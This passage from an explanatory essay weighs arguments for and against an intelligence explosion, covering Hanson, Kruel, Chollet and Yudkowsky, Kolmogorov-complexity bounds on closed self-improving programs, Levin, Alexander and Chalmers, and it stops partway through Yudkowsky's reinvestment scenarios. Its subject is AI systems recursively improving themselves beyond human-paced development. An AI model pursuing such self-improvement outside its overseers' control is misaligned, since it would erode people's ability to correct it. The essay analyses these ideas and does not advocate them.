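The contrary sequence is a bigger problem for predictors that are fast enough to use, because printing it takes hardly more work than running the predictor. An opponent with a copy of any practical predictor could therefore easily produce the sequence that defeats it. Long predictors have this weakness as well as short ones, and so do people, if brains work like programs. People get by despite it because most of what they predict isn't designed to contradict their expectations.

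"Long" in this theorem may not be very long. A million bits is 125 kilobytes, smaller than a typical phone photo.

### Hanson's many pieces

The economist Robin Hanson doubts a short recipe for a different reason. He thinks ability comes from a great many separate pieces of content, such as facts, skills and tools, and that no single principle can replace them. On this view, machines get better the way economies do, through many mostly small improvements in different places. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length in blog posts, and then in person in 2011.

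Hanson gives insects as one example. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he said that an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings. He expected AI researchers to reply that they could already reproduce an insect's core functions. But he thought engineers couldn't yet solve all the small, messy problems that insects solve, even if they tried. AI Impacts summarised his point by saying that having as much computing hardware as an insect is not enough.

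The example shows that engineers lacked something other than hardware, but not whether it was a thousand little tricks or one learning algorithm. Lacking either would explain why they couldn't build a good artificial bee. It is also hard to generalize from insects to people, because bees are born with many of their abilities, while engineers learn most of theirs.

Hanson's other argument is that few technologies behave the way a sudden explosion would require. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) wrote that very lumpy advances are quite rare, as are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three properties would be rarer still.

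This is a reasonable place to start, but the track record of technology in general is weak evidence about an unusual case. Large language models are already useful across a wide range of work, so the second property can't be very improbable for AI. Secrecy affects whether one project gets far ahead of the rest, but not whether machines can keep designing better machines.

Hanson argues mainly against what he calls a local explosion, in which a small team with tiny resources by world standards finds one big innovation in AI software architecture and its system then improves very quickly. He describes this scenario in a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson doesn't think the world as a whole has to keep growing at its present pace. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, cites him among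 those who argue that the growth rate of the world economy is likely to jump again, as it has before. So someone can accept the many-pieces view and still expect ever better machines, as long as a whole economy produces them.

Magnus Vinding puts even more weight on tools. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he points out, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People would soon start improving the machines, but many engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can't double more than once or twice. This argument is good for engines but applies less well to software, where better methods can bring much larger gains, as they did for 3-SAT.

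### Kruel's haystack

Kruel's main doubt was whether any person or machine would know where to look for much better algorithms, if they exist. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* he compared the search to finding a needle in a haystack, because "unknown unknowns are not signposted".

Kruel imagined uploading a Babylonian mathematician to a supercomputer. He asked whether this man, even with a full explanation of how his own mind worked, would discover modern physics just by thinking faster. He also asked whether a chimpanzee's brain would become as intelligent as a person's if it ran a million times as fast. Kruel also thought that important discoveries depend on many people with different interests trying things that look pointless at the time. When Benoît Mandelbrot studied fractals, nobody could foresee that filmmakers would use them to draw landscapes. Kruel argued that an AI with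 one simple goal would lack the variety of motives that leads a society to such discoveries.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* also compares intelligence to a searchlight for things nobody knows to look for, which makes the condition for an explosion clearer. A brighter light reaches further, but the next discovery may also be further away. If each discovery makes the light reach 10% further and the next one is only 5% further away, the search speeds up. If the percentages are swapped, it slows down and may stop. Kruel saw no reason to assume that the search would speed up, but he gave no measurements suggesting that it would slow down.

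Many improvements can also be found step by step, so a needle in a haystack is a misleading picture of them. You get no hint that you are close to a needle until you touch it, but a programmer who makes a training program 3% faster can measure the gain, keep the change and continue from there. Evolution produced the human brain in a similar way, selecting only on whether animals survived and had offspring.

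Kruel accepted that evolution is good at this kind of search and that intelligence has several advantages over it, since people can plan, run experiments, copy each other's solutions and cross gaps where every small step would make things worse. But he thought that evolution and intelligence both depend on luck for anything really new. If luck means trying enough different things, a machine that can run a million trials a day will have more of it than a person who can run three. His doubt is harder to answer when the trials are slow physical experiments, like those for which the uploaded Babylonian would have needed a laboratory.

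The worry about variety seems weaker. A drug company whose only goal is profit may still pay for dozens of unrelated lines of research, because it doesn't know which will succeed. A machine with one goal could do the same. A reader of *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* added that returns to intelligence seem to have accelerated up to the level of a smart human. That is some evidence against an early limit, although the dispute is about levels above that.

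One of Kruel's questions in 2011 was why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from only the rules. A reader later replied under the same post that this had now happened. DeepMind's AlphaZero, the program in Byrnes's comparison, started with only the rules of Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and became superhuman at each in less than 24 hours.

Vinding objected that this was not progress from zero to superhuman in a day, since people had spent decades developing the hardware and many years on the algorithm. AlphaZero also wasn't unbeatable. In 100 games of chess against a year-old version of the program Stockfish, running on hardware that wasn't ideal, it won 28 and drew 72. In Go it won 60 games against an earlier system and lost 40. These points are fair and support Hanson's picture of gradual progress. But nobody wrote AlphaZero's knowledge of openings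 and endgames into it, and one fairly general method produced a large body of skill in each of three games.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued that intelligence always belongs to a particular body, environment and culture, so nobody can increase it without limit by improving a brain alone. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the charity Kruel had criticized under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. He was testing whether Chollet's arguments ruled out an explosion, not trying to prove that one will happen.

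Chollet's most mathematical argument was the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He took this to mean that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied with a rule for guessing coin tosses that goes back to Laplace. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

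(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads about 2/3. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, a predictor built with that figure would do better at first, but Laplace's rule nearly catches up after a couple of hundred tosses. Laplace's rule can also adapt to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, which the specialised predictor can't do. A person is more general still, because they can see that HTHTHTHT alternates, a pattern Laplace's rule can't detect.

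None of these methods beats chance on average over all possible sequences, because nearly all possible sequences have no pattern. If all sequences were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another, but in our world they aren't equally likely. Like Legg's theorem, the no-free-lunch theorem covers sequences that nobody is likely to encounter.

Chollet also suggested that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus might never learn to control eight arms, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head. Yudkowsky thought this could be true of the parts of the brain that control movement, but considered it an open question how rigid they are. A built-in expectation can work like having seen 72 heads and 26 tails before the first toss of a coin. Laplace's rule would then start with an estimated 0.73 chance of heads. If the coin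 really lands heads 7% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 0.13 after 1,000 tosses and 0.08 after 10,000. The bias slows learning but doesn't prevent it. People who could never move an octopus's arms directly could probably also learn to steer a robot octopus from a console, as they learn to fly aircraft.

As evidence for the role of culture, Chollet cited children who grow up in the wild, away from other people, and don't develop normal human intelligence or acquire language later. Yudkowsky compared this to vision. The visual part of the brain doesn't develop properly without light, but that doesn't mean that all the machinery for seeing comes from the light. Children have always grown up among other people, so natural selection didn't favor an ability to develop without them. The failure of isolated children to develop normally shows that some input from others is necessary,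 but not how much, or how quickly a differently built learner could take it in.

Much of the disagreement is about this step from needing "some" experience to needing "a lot". Chollet was right that no system learns a particular world without experience of it. But his conclusion follows only if the necessary experience is so extensive, or so slow to collect, that better learning methods barely help. Yudkowsky saw no argument for that in the essay.

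Chollet added that exceptionally intelligent people don't take over the world, and that no individual could build a human-level AI. He wrote that civilisation does such things, using books, computers and billions of brains. Yudkowsky answered that humans are too alike for the first point to show a limit on what intelligence can do. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than anyone else's, and the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket didn't show that humans would fail too. In reply to the point about civilisation, he wrote that no one person could have reinvented the strategy of Go and then beaten the masters, but AlphaGo Zero, an earlier relative of AlphaZero, taught itself to do so in three days. He also mentioned a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who had coordinated their moves online.

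The chess example proves less than Yudkowsky wanted, because a thousand weaker players mostly give the champion's opponents the same kind of advice, while a thousand scientists know different things and can divide the work. Go, unlike research, always has a clear winner, which also limited Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero. Yudkowsky had no example of an "AGI Zero" overtaking people at reasoning and scientific research as AlphaGo Zero had at Go, though he saw no strong reason why one couldn't.

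Developments since 2017 support parts of both positions. Kruel had expected people to improve separate expert systems in small steps over long periods. By 2026 a single language model could write software, translate, work on mathematical proofs and answer questions about medicine, and nobody had programmed these skills into it one at a time. That is good evidence that a general learning method can acquire very different abilities. But while AlphaGo Zero started from nothing, language models first learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This is roughly what Chollet meant by culture, and the models took it in far faster than any child could. Hanson's many pieces therefore seem to be real, but engineers didn't have to write them by hand, because the models learned most of them from what people had already written.

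## The view that a closed program cannot make itself smarter

Hanson and Kruel doubted that anyone would find a short recipe for intelligence. Some critics go further and argue that a program, however much it already contains, can't build anything smarter than itself without outside input. The mathematics they rely on is correct, and it tightly limits the growth of Kolmogorov complexity. But it limits intelligence only if a smarter program has to be more complex, which is not true in general.

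### Machines that build simpler machines

A machine that makes bolts is much more complicated than a bolt, and most factories are more complicated than their products. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann wondered how this fitted with living things, which make copies of themselves and have evolved into more complicated forms. He concluded, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, that machines below a critical size can only make things less complicated than themselves, while machines above it can build others at least as complicated as themselves, and the process can become "explosive".

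Von Neumann used "complication" to mean "the potentiality to do things", and he explicitly set aside how intricate the machine itself is. His threshold therefore concerned ability, though he never defined it exactly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one could measure the threshold by the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine. Description length is a different quantity from ability, and much of the later argument depends on treating them as the same.

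Von Neumann also worked out how a machine could avoid making simpler offspring. His design has three parts and a tape that describes them:

1. A constructor builds any machine from its description.
2. A copier duplicates any description without interpreting it.
3. A controller has the copier duplicate the tape, has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine.

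The offspring then has everything its parent had. The tape works both as instructions to follow and as text to copy, so it doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would need its own description, and so on forever. Designers can also add a fourth part with another function and describe it on the tape. If a random disturbance changes that description, all later generations inherit the change, and selection can preserve it if it is useful.

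So machines don't logically have to build simpler machines. But this design produces better machines only through random changes and selection, and both come from outside the machine.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, called von Neumann's problem the "complexity barrier" and compared it to the decades in which AI researchers built programs meant to keep improving themselves, all of which stalled at a low level. Many people in the field concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and they called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and stalls when run repeatedly on its own code. The first run might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more it reaches a version that it can't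 improve.

Hall accepted that many particular programs stall but not that all must. If all had to stall, he argued, evolution would have stopped at single-celled life, because bigger organisms gave it far more possibilities to search through. He found the scientific community the most persuasive example. Individual scientists have limited memories and eventually die, but there seems to be no limit to what scientists can learn collectively. Hall reasoned that if engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that works like a scientific community, and he concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible.

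Evolution and science are good answers to the claim that improvement always stalls, but neither is a closed system. Evolution depends on mutations and on which animals survive, and science depends on experiments.

### The bound on a closed chain

The programmer Matt Mahoney stated the worry about closed systems precisely in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), a post to a mailing list about the future of AI. The post listed arguments for and against recursive self-improvement (RSI). One argument against it was that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity.

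A few months later Mahoney announced a draft paper on the subject. Another subscriber, Denis (2008), quoted the announcement in *Re: A model of RSI*, along with a further message in which Mahoney said that self-improvement must not use any outside information that was unavailable at the start. He therefore excluded evolution, human education, economic development and even machine learning, which leaves only closed systems.

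According to Yampolskiy's summary, the draft defines a goal as a rule that gives every output a score. One program improves on another if it scores higher for at least one running time and no lower for any other. A seed program is recursively self-improving if it writes a successor that improves on it, the successor does the same, and so on forever.

Call the seed P₀ and its nth successor Pₙ. Since nothing comes in from outside, P₀ completely determines P₁, P₁ determines P₂, and so on. Anyone who has the seed and the number n can therefore reproduce Pₙ:

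1. Start with P₀.
2. Run the current program until it writes its successor, then continue with the successor.
3. After n rounds, print the current program.

A program that does this contains P₀, the number n and a short loop, so

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₀) + K(n) + c

where c is the length of the loop, which is the same for every seed and every n.

Suppose the seed has a complexity of 8 million bits, or one megabyte. A number up to a billion has at most 30 binary digits, and about 10 more bits are enough to mark where it ends, so K(n) is at most about 40. After a billion generations, the complexity of the latest program is therefore at most 8,000,040 bits plus the constant. The bound would allow the complexity to double only if n took about 8 million bits to write, which is roughly 10^2,400,000 generations.

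The gain can be even smaller if the seed includes a rule such as "stop at the first program that passes this test", because then nobody needs to specify n and the complexity rises by at most a constant. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and then prints the winner of the final round. The winner may look intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is hardly greater than that of the short program that produced it.

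Yampolskiy reports Mahoney's result as a limit of O(log n) on the complexity of Pₙ, and infers that such systems could gain very little knowledge in practice. The logarithm limits only the growth in complexity, so the limit on the total must also include the seed's own complexity.

Even so, a closed program can keep improving forever by Mahoney's definition. Mahoney said he had written a recursively self-improving program, though a "rather trivial" one. If the goal is to print large numbers, for example, the first program could print 1 and write a copy of itself with the 1 changed to a 2. That copy would print 2 and write a program that prints 3, and so on. Each program prints a larger number than the last, but the complexity grows slowly because only that number changes. Mahoney soon agreed with Denis that the definition did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple one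 that does better when it has more time.

The bound also depends on the system having no source of random bits. A program with such a source can add a million random bits to its successor, which raises the successor's complexity by about a million bits without making it smarter.

### Does a smarter program have to be more complex?

A Twitter user called @atroyn argued that Kolmogorov complexity makes recursive self-improvement impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a forum post that answers him, describes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

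1. One program is more intelligent than another if it predicts the world better.
2. Suppose that a program p₁, with complexity k₁, writes a more intelligent program p₂ without any outside help.
3. Because p₂ is more intelligent, its complexity must be greater than k₁.
4. But p₁ is all anyone needs to produce p₂, so the complexity of p₂ can't be greater than k₁.
5. This is a contradiction, so p₁ cannot write p₂.

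The claim that p₂ can't be more complex than p₁ is Mahoney's bound for a single generation, and is true apart from the constant. The mistake is the claim that a more intelligent program must be more complex. A predictor's Kolmogorov complexity covers everything about how it turns observations into predictions, including its errors. As the post points out, an ideal reasoner can have a short description, as Solomonoff's predictor does. A flawed reasoner may need a much longer one, because the description has to specify exactly how the reasoner errs.

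A correct program for multiplying any two whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 needs only a few lines, even though it covers 100 million pairs. Suppose another program gives wrong answers for 1% of the pairs, chosen at random. Just specifying which million pairs these are takes about 8 million bits, so the worse program is thousands of times as complex as the correct one.

If the faulty program can also add correctly and has instructions to check every product by repeated addition, it can find all its errors without outside help and then replace its multiplication table with the correct rule. The successor is better at multiplication, and its complexity is nearly 8 million bits lower.

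A reader of the post gave an example from physics. One program stores a hundred measurements of a ball thrown on the Moon and draws straight lines between them. A better program calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its starting velocity and the Moon's gravity. It predicts the ball's path more accurately and stores less data.

Yudkowsky had made a similar reply to an older version of the argument. He imagined a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, in which life evolves and civilisations spread between galaxies and do science for trillions of years. By definition, the complexity of everything in that universe put together is at most about 400 bits. The person who wrote the program has a far more complex brain, because it takes many more bits to specify one particular brain, but nobody would say that this person is more capable than the civilisations. No real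 computer could run the simulation, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't take running time into account. (In practice, a program can also improve simply by becoming faster.)

### Would it already have to be that smart?

Mahoney also listed an argument that doesn't involve complexity, which is that an agent would already need to be as smart as a smarter agent to build it reliably, or even to test it. Yampolskiy presents this as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program R can't solve a certain problem. If R rewrites itself and the new version solves the problem, then R could solve it after all, because the rewriting was part of R's solution. So no rewrite can let R solve it.

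This proof uses "can't solve" in two ways. If it means that the current version of R can't solve the problem, a later version may still solve it without contradiction, just as someone who can't read French today may be able to read it next year. If it means that nothing R does, including writing successors, will ever lead to a solution, the conclusion follows, but only because the proof assumes that self-improvement won't work.

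Yudkowsky joked that by this reasoning Einstein's mother must have been an outstanding physicist. This is slightly unfair to the critics, because Einstein learned physics from books and other people, and a closed program can't learn from outside sources. Yudkowsky's better example is a planet's whole ecology, which may in some sense be implicit in the first molecule that copied itself, yet can do far more in a given time than that molecule could.

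### When the seed is already the shortest program at its level

Part of @atroyn's argument still holds if the seed is already the shortest program that predicts as well as it does, which some readers of *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* thought was what he meant. In that case, no better predictor can be shorter than the seed, and a much better one may have to be much longer. Even after a billion generations, a closed chain could improve only as much as an additional 40 bits plus a constant allow.

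But that might still be a lot. Changing "search for a minute" to "search for a century" takes only a few bits, and a program that searches for a century may do much better.

People are also unlikely to start with the shortest possible program, because the software they write contains duplicated code, clumsy methods and mistakes. They generally couldn't confirm that a seed was the shortest at its level of ability, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The shortest programs at a high level of ability may well be as impractically slow as Hutter's AIXItl. One reader added that even the shortest predictor might do something people would call self-improvement while working out its answer.

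Legg's theorem does put a ceiling on closed systems. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to m bits must itself have a complexity of more than m minus a constant. Combining this with the bound on successors gives

m < K(P₀) + K(n) + c′

where c′ combines the two constants. If c′ is less than 99,000 bits, say, an 8-million-bit seed can't produce, within a billion generations, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 8.1 million bits. However, the sequences that only long predictors can learn are the ones Legg called practically impossible to compute, so this ceiling is unlikely to affect anyone.

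Mathematics has a similar limit. The halting problem is to determine which programs eventually stop. No program solves it for all programs, and one that solves it for every program up to a certain length must be about that long itself. According to the older argument that Yudkowsky was answering, a closed system therefore can't get better at mathematics, because it can't raise its complexity.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the limit a program's size places on its abilities is far above what programs actually achieve. A Turing machine with 500 states (the internal settings that determine what it does next) can't solve the halting problem for all machines much larger than itself, but he would be amazed if one could solve it even for all machines with up to 50 states. A program can therefore improve greatly without getting near the limit. A program that adds random bits to itself raises the limit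 but learns no mathematics.

He also doubted that outside data would help much with mathematics. With enough memory, a closed system could go through every observation it might make and work out how it would react to each. If one of those observations were a brilliant proof, the system could find the same proof without making the observation. By observing the stars, a system mainly learns which of the many possible universes it is in, and where it is in that universe.

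### Levin's conservation of information

Leonid Levin, who devised the universal search method, has a more useful way to describe what a closed system can't gain. It uses mutual information, which measures how much two strings have in common:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

Here K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both strings. Suppose that x and y each record a million coin tosses. If the two sets of tosses are independent, the shortest program is about 2 million bits long, so the mutual information of x and y is about zero. If y is a copy of x, the shortest program is only about 1 million bits long, so their mutual information is about 1 million bits.

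Levin (2013) explains in *Forbidden Information* that no algorithm, random process, or combination of the two can increase the mutual information between a string and a specific target string, except by a small constant or through a lucky guess. A random string has only about a 2^(−k) chance of containing k bits of information about the target. If the target is a list of coin tosses in a sealed envelope, the chance of guessing 20 bits of it is about one in a million.

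Randomness does help with some tasks. No algorithm can keep producing longer and longer strings that can't be compressed to half their length, but rolling dice does this easily. The resulting strings are complex, but they contain no information about the contents of the envelope.

Levin was mainly interested in the mathematical questions that axioms must leave open by Gödel's theorem. Gödel thought people might answer them by coming to see that new axioms are true, and he didn't think a machine could imitate this. Levin proved that any method that settles all questions of up to n bits must contain nearly all the information in the first n bits of a certain uncomputable sequence. He thought it reasonable to assume that no physical process can increase information about a specific sequence. If so, people can't answer all the open questions either.

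This is an assumption about physics, not part of the theorem. If true, it applies equally to brains, laboratories and civilisations, so it can't explain why people could build something smarter than themselves and a machine could not.

By the theorem, a closed program can learn only those facts about the world that can be worked out from the seed's contents. A program that has no data about Paris can't work out the street plan, however many successors it writes. But it can calculate a million digits of pi, which contain very little information in Levin's sense. The same is true of any proof or algorithm that the program can recognise, because in principle it could find it by trying every possibility. Conservation of information therefore allows a closed program to develop better mathematics, write better software and make better use of the data that the seed already has.

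### Alexander's knowing machines

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) gives an argument against the intelligence explosion that doesn't use Kolmogorov complexity. His agents are like machines that sit in an empty room and list everything they know, forever. They make no observations and have unlimited time. Everything they know is true, they know all logical truths, and if they know A and know that A implies B, they know B.

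He measures their intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond infinity. Certain programs can represent ordinals:

- A program that prints nothing represents 0.
- A program that prints that program represents 1, a program that prints the program for 1 represents 2, and so on.
- A program that goes on forever and prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers represents ω, the first infinite ordinal.
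- A program that prints the program for ω represents ω + 1.

In general, a program that prints only programs that represent ordinals itself represents the smallest ordinal larger than all of theirs. To reach larger ordinals, people have to notice a pattern and write a program that jumps past it. Alexander conjectured that each jump takes more intelligence than the last. He defined the level of an agent A, written ‖A‖, as the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which A knows a program.

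His main theorem is about what he called total endorsement. Agent A totally endorses agent B if A knows that everything B knows is true and also knows B's code. He proved that ‖A‖ is then greater than ‖B‖:

1. From B's code, A can construct a program q that prints every program that B knows to represent an ordinal.
2. A knows that B is always right, so A knows that everything q prints really does represent an ordinal.
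3. So A knows that q represents an ordinal too, namely the smallest one larger than all those B knows, which is ‖B‖.
4. Since A knows a program for ‖B‖, its own level must be higher than ‖B‖.

For example, if B knows programs for all the finite numbers and nothing beyond them, its level is ω. A can then work out that q represents ω, so A's level is at least ω + 1.

A descending series of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps. The first step down from ω leads to some finite number, perhaps a million, and after that there can be at most a million more steps. So there can be no infinite chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next. Even someone who rejects ordinals as a measure of intelligence has to accept this conclusion.

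To apply the theorem to an intelligence explosion, Alexander argued that a machine that designs another will presumably know its successor's code and make sure that the successor doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods. In that case the designer totally endorses its successor and must be smarter than it. The successor may later learn from observations, but someone could give the designer the same observations, and the argument would apply again. Alexander concluded that an intelligence explosion is not a "foregone conclusion", though his results don't rule one out.

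The proof is valid, but a machine can design another without totally endorsing it. Total endorsement requires the designer to know for certain that its successor will never accept a false mathematical statement, which is much more than knowing that the successor has passed every test. An earlier result by the logician William Reinhardt, which Alexander cites, shows that an agent of this kind can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. So a machine that knows its own code and makes an exact copy of itself doesn't totally endorse the copy. Computers copy programs all the time, yet the theorem doesn't apply to copying, which is the simplest case of one machine producing another just as good.

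The levels also describe what the agents would know given infinite time, so a successor that reaches the same knowledge a million times faster does not count as smarter. Even a designer that does totally endorse its products can make a long series of ever better ones. Alexander describes a master agent that spends eternity designing smarter and smarter agents, all below its own level.

Alexander also found a way around the theorem. Two machines could each write half of a successor's code and keep it secret from the other. Neither would know all the code, so neither could totally endorse the successor, which might then be smarter than both. He compared this to a biological principle that no infinite line of organisms can reproduce only asexually. If secrecy can make the difference, the theorem seems to concern what designers can know about their successors more than what they can build.

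### A threshold of self-reference

Zhang and colleagues propose an AI equivalent of von Neumann's critical size. They think a system can keep improving itself only if it can simulate its own workings well enough to find and fix its faults, an ability they call introspection.

The starting point is a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. For any computable procedure f that turns each program into a program, there is some program e that behaves exactly like f(e). A program can therefore use its own code without being given a copy. The simplest examples are quines, programs that print their own text. Like von Neumann's machine, they use one piece of text both as instructions and as something to copy.

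The paper builds a self-improving program from this theorem by giving f three stages:

f = M ∘ V ∘ f_T

Here f_T simulates a program for at most T steps, V evaluates the result, and M modifies the program accordingly. Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program that simulates its own code, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself, which can then do the same.

Kleene's theorem implies that such programs exist as long as V and M always finish. The paper also proves that these programs can change any part of themselves, including the part that makes the changes, and that no general method can determine whether a change is an improvement. It further proves that any finite, self-contained program with complete control over its own modification must have two parts, like von Neumann's machine, one that runs and one that describes the first.

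Zhang and colleagues present the threshold as a conjecture. They propose that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this kind of structure, but add that having the structure wouldn't guarantee better and better performance. They also think that today's language models are below the threshold, though they describe this as a judgement about how the models work, not a consequence of Kleene's theorem.

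A quine, which is a program that prints its own source code, can fit on one line, so self-reference alone can't be what most systems lack. The difficult part is finding a V that distinguishes better programs from worse ones and an M that produces better ones, and the construction assumes both. As evidence for the conjecture, Zhang and colleagues cite language models that stop improving after a few rounds of criticising and rewriting their own answers, and that often do worse when they revise their reasoning without outside feedback. A missing self-model could explain this, but so could poor evaluation. Zhang and colleagues call unreliable internal feedback the main bottleneck, and add that training on AI-generated text could degrade even a system with a perfect model of itself.

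Introspection doesn't avoid Mahoney's bound either, because a program that simulates itself gets no outside data by doing so. Its successors may still be much better programs.

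## The view that an explosion needs no simple algorithm

Good made no claim about a short program in his argument, and neither did later writers in their more careful versions. Several defenders of the intelligence explosion have set out exactly what they assume. Most of them need an assumption about how much each generation of machines can improve on the last, and that is just as hard to establish as the existence of a simple algorithm.

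### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers restated Good's argument in terms of three levels of ability. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
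4. So there will be AI++.

He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. Every premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using an ability it has, such as a war, a ban, or a lack of interest in building successors.

Chalmers's main support for premise 1 is brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Emulation would require no theory of intelligence, let alone a short one, and the resulting program would be enormous. He also argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to do it faster. He thought software was the main bottleneck and that people still had to find "the right algorithms", but he didn't say these would be short.

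Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to get more intelligent ones. He noted that ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because people can nearly always improve a program or a training process. If the first AI were an emulation, Chalmers expected that emulated researchers on fast hardware would help find an extendible method.

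Premise 3 contains the explosion itself. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its maker AI₀, and let δ be the ratio of their intelligence, say 1.1. Then:

1. AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀, so it can design systems 10% more intelligent than any that AI₀ can design.
2. The best that AI₀ could design was at least as good as AI₁, so AI₁ can build an AI₂ at least 10% more intelligent than itself.
3. The same reasoning applies to AI₂, AI₃ and so on.

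At 10% per generation, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. The first step relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He pointed out that the thesis only needs to hold for perhaps 100 generations within one class of systems, provided that people can build the first member of the class and each member can build the next.

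Whether gains are "proportionate" also depends on how one measures them. Suppose one test gives four successive machines scores of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Another test ranks them in the same order but uses a logarithmic scale, so their scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each gain is 100% on the first test, but the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33% on the second. Chalmers proposed using a measure that fits the ordinary idea of intelligence, or replacing intelligence with a specific ability such as programming. The argument would then require that better programmers can build proportionately better programmers, and that programming ability brings other abilities people care about, such as doing science.

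A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone who has been taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would believe this, though it has the same form as Good's argument. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. Machines don't share those limits, but they could have others. The parody shows that an argument of this form fails unless proportionality holds.

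### McDermott's objection

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude this, since each machine in the series must be better than the last by at least a fixed amount, δ. The definitions do exclude it, but they can't guarantee that such machines will exist, and Chalmers acknowledged that their existence depends on proportionality.

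McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that "small finite extendibility is enough" for premise 2, which only has to get from AI to AI+, and that premise 3 doesn't use extendible methods at all. He expected AI++ to come from more intelligent systems that keep thinking of new methods, not from any single method, and compared this to leaping between hills instead of climbing just one.

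Each generation could replace the previous generation's algorithm with a completely different one, just as people got from sailing ships to jet aircraft by inventing new technology rather than improving sails. This is a good answer to the objection that an explosion needs a simple algorithm that can be improved again and again.

But airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s, so finding new methods in the past doesn't guarantee finding another. Chalmers's reply makes his argument depend more on the proportionality thesis, because every generation must now find a sufficiently better method, whether by extending an old one or inventing a new one. He accepted this, and thought the prospects for a full explosion might depend largely on that thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had concentrated on it.

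### Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment

In Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the same issue appears as a question about investment. A system can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then let it do more thinking. Yudkowsky asked how large the returns on this "cognitive reinvestment" are. (For replies to people who think that an explosion is impossible in principle, he referred readers to Chalmers and to a survey by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon.)

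He introduced the idea with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, though not as an argument by analogy. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. In the Chicago pile k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because the pile depended on the small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on k.

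Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities for AI:

- If k is below 1, there is a "fizzle". Getting slightly better results takes vastly more work, so reinvestment soon adds almost nothing.
- If k is slightly above 1, there is a "combustion". AI gradually takes over more of the world's research and economic growth speeds up, but no single system gets far ahead.
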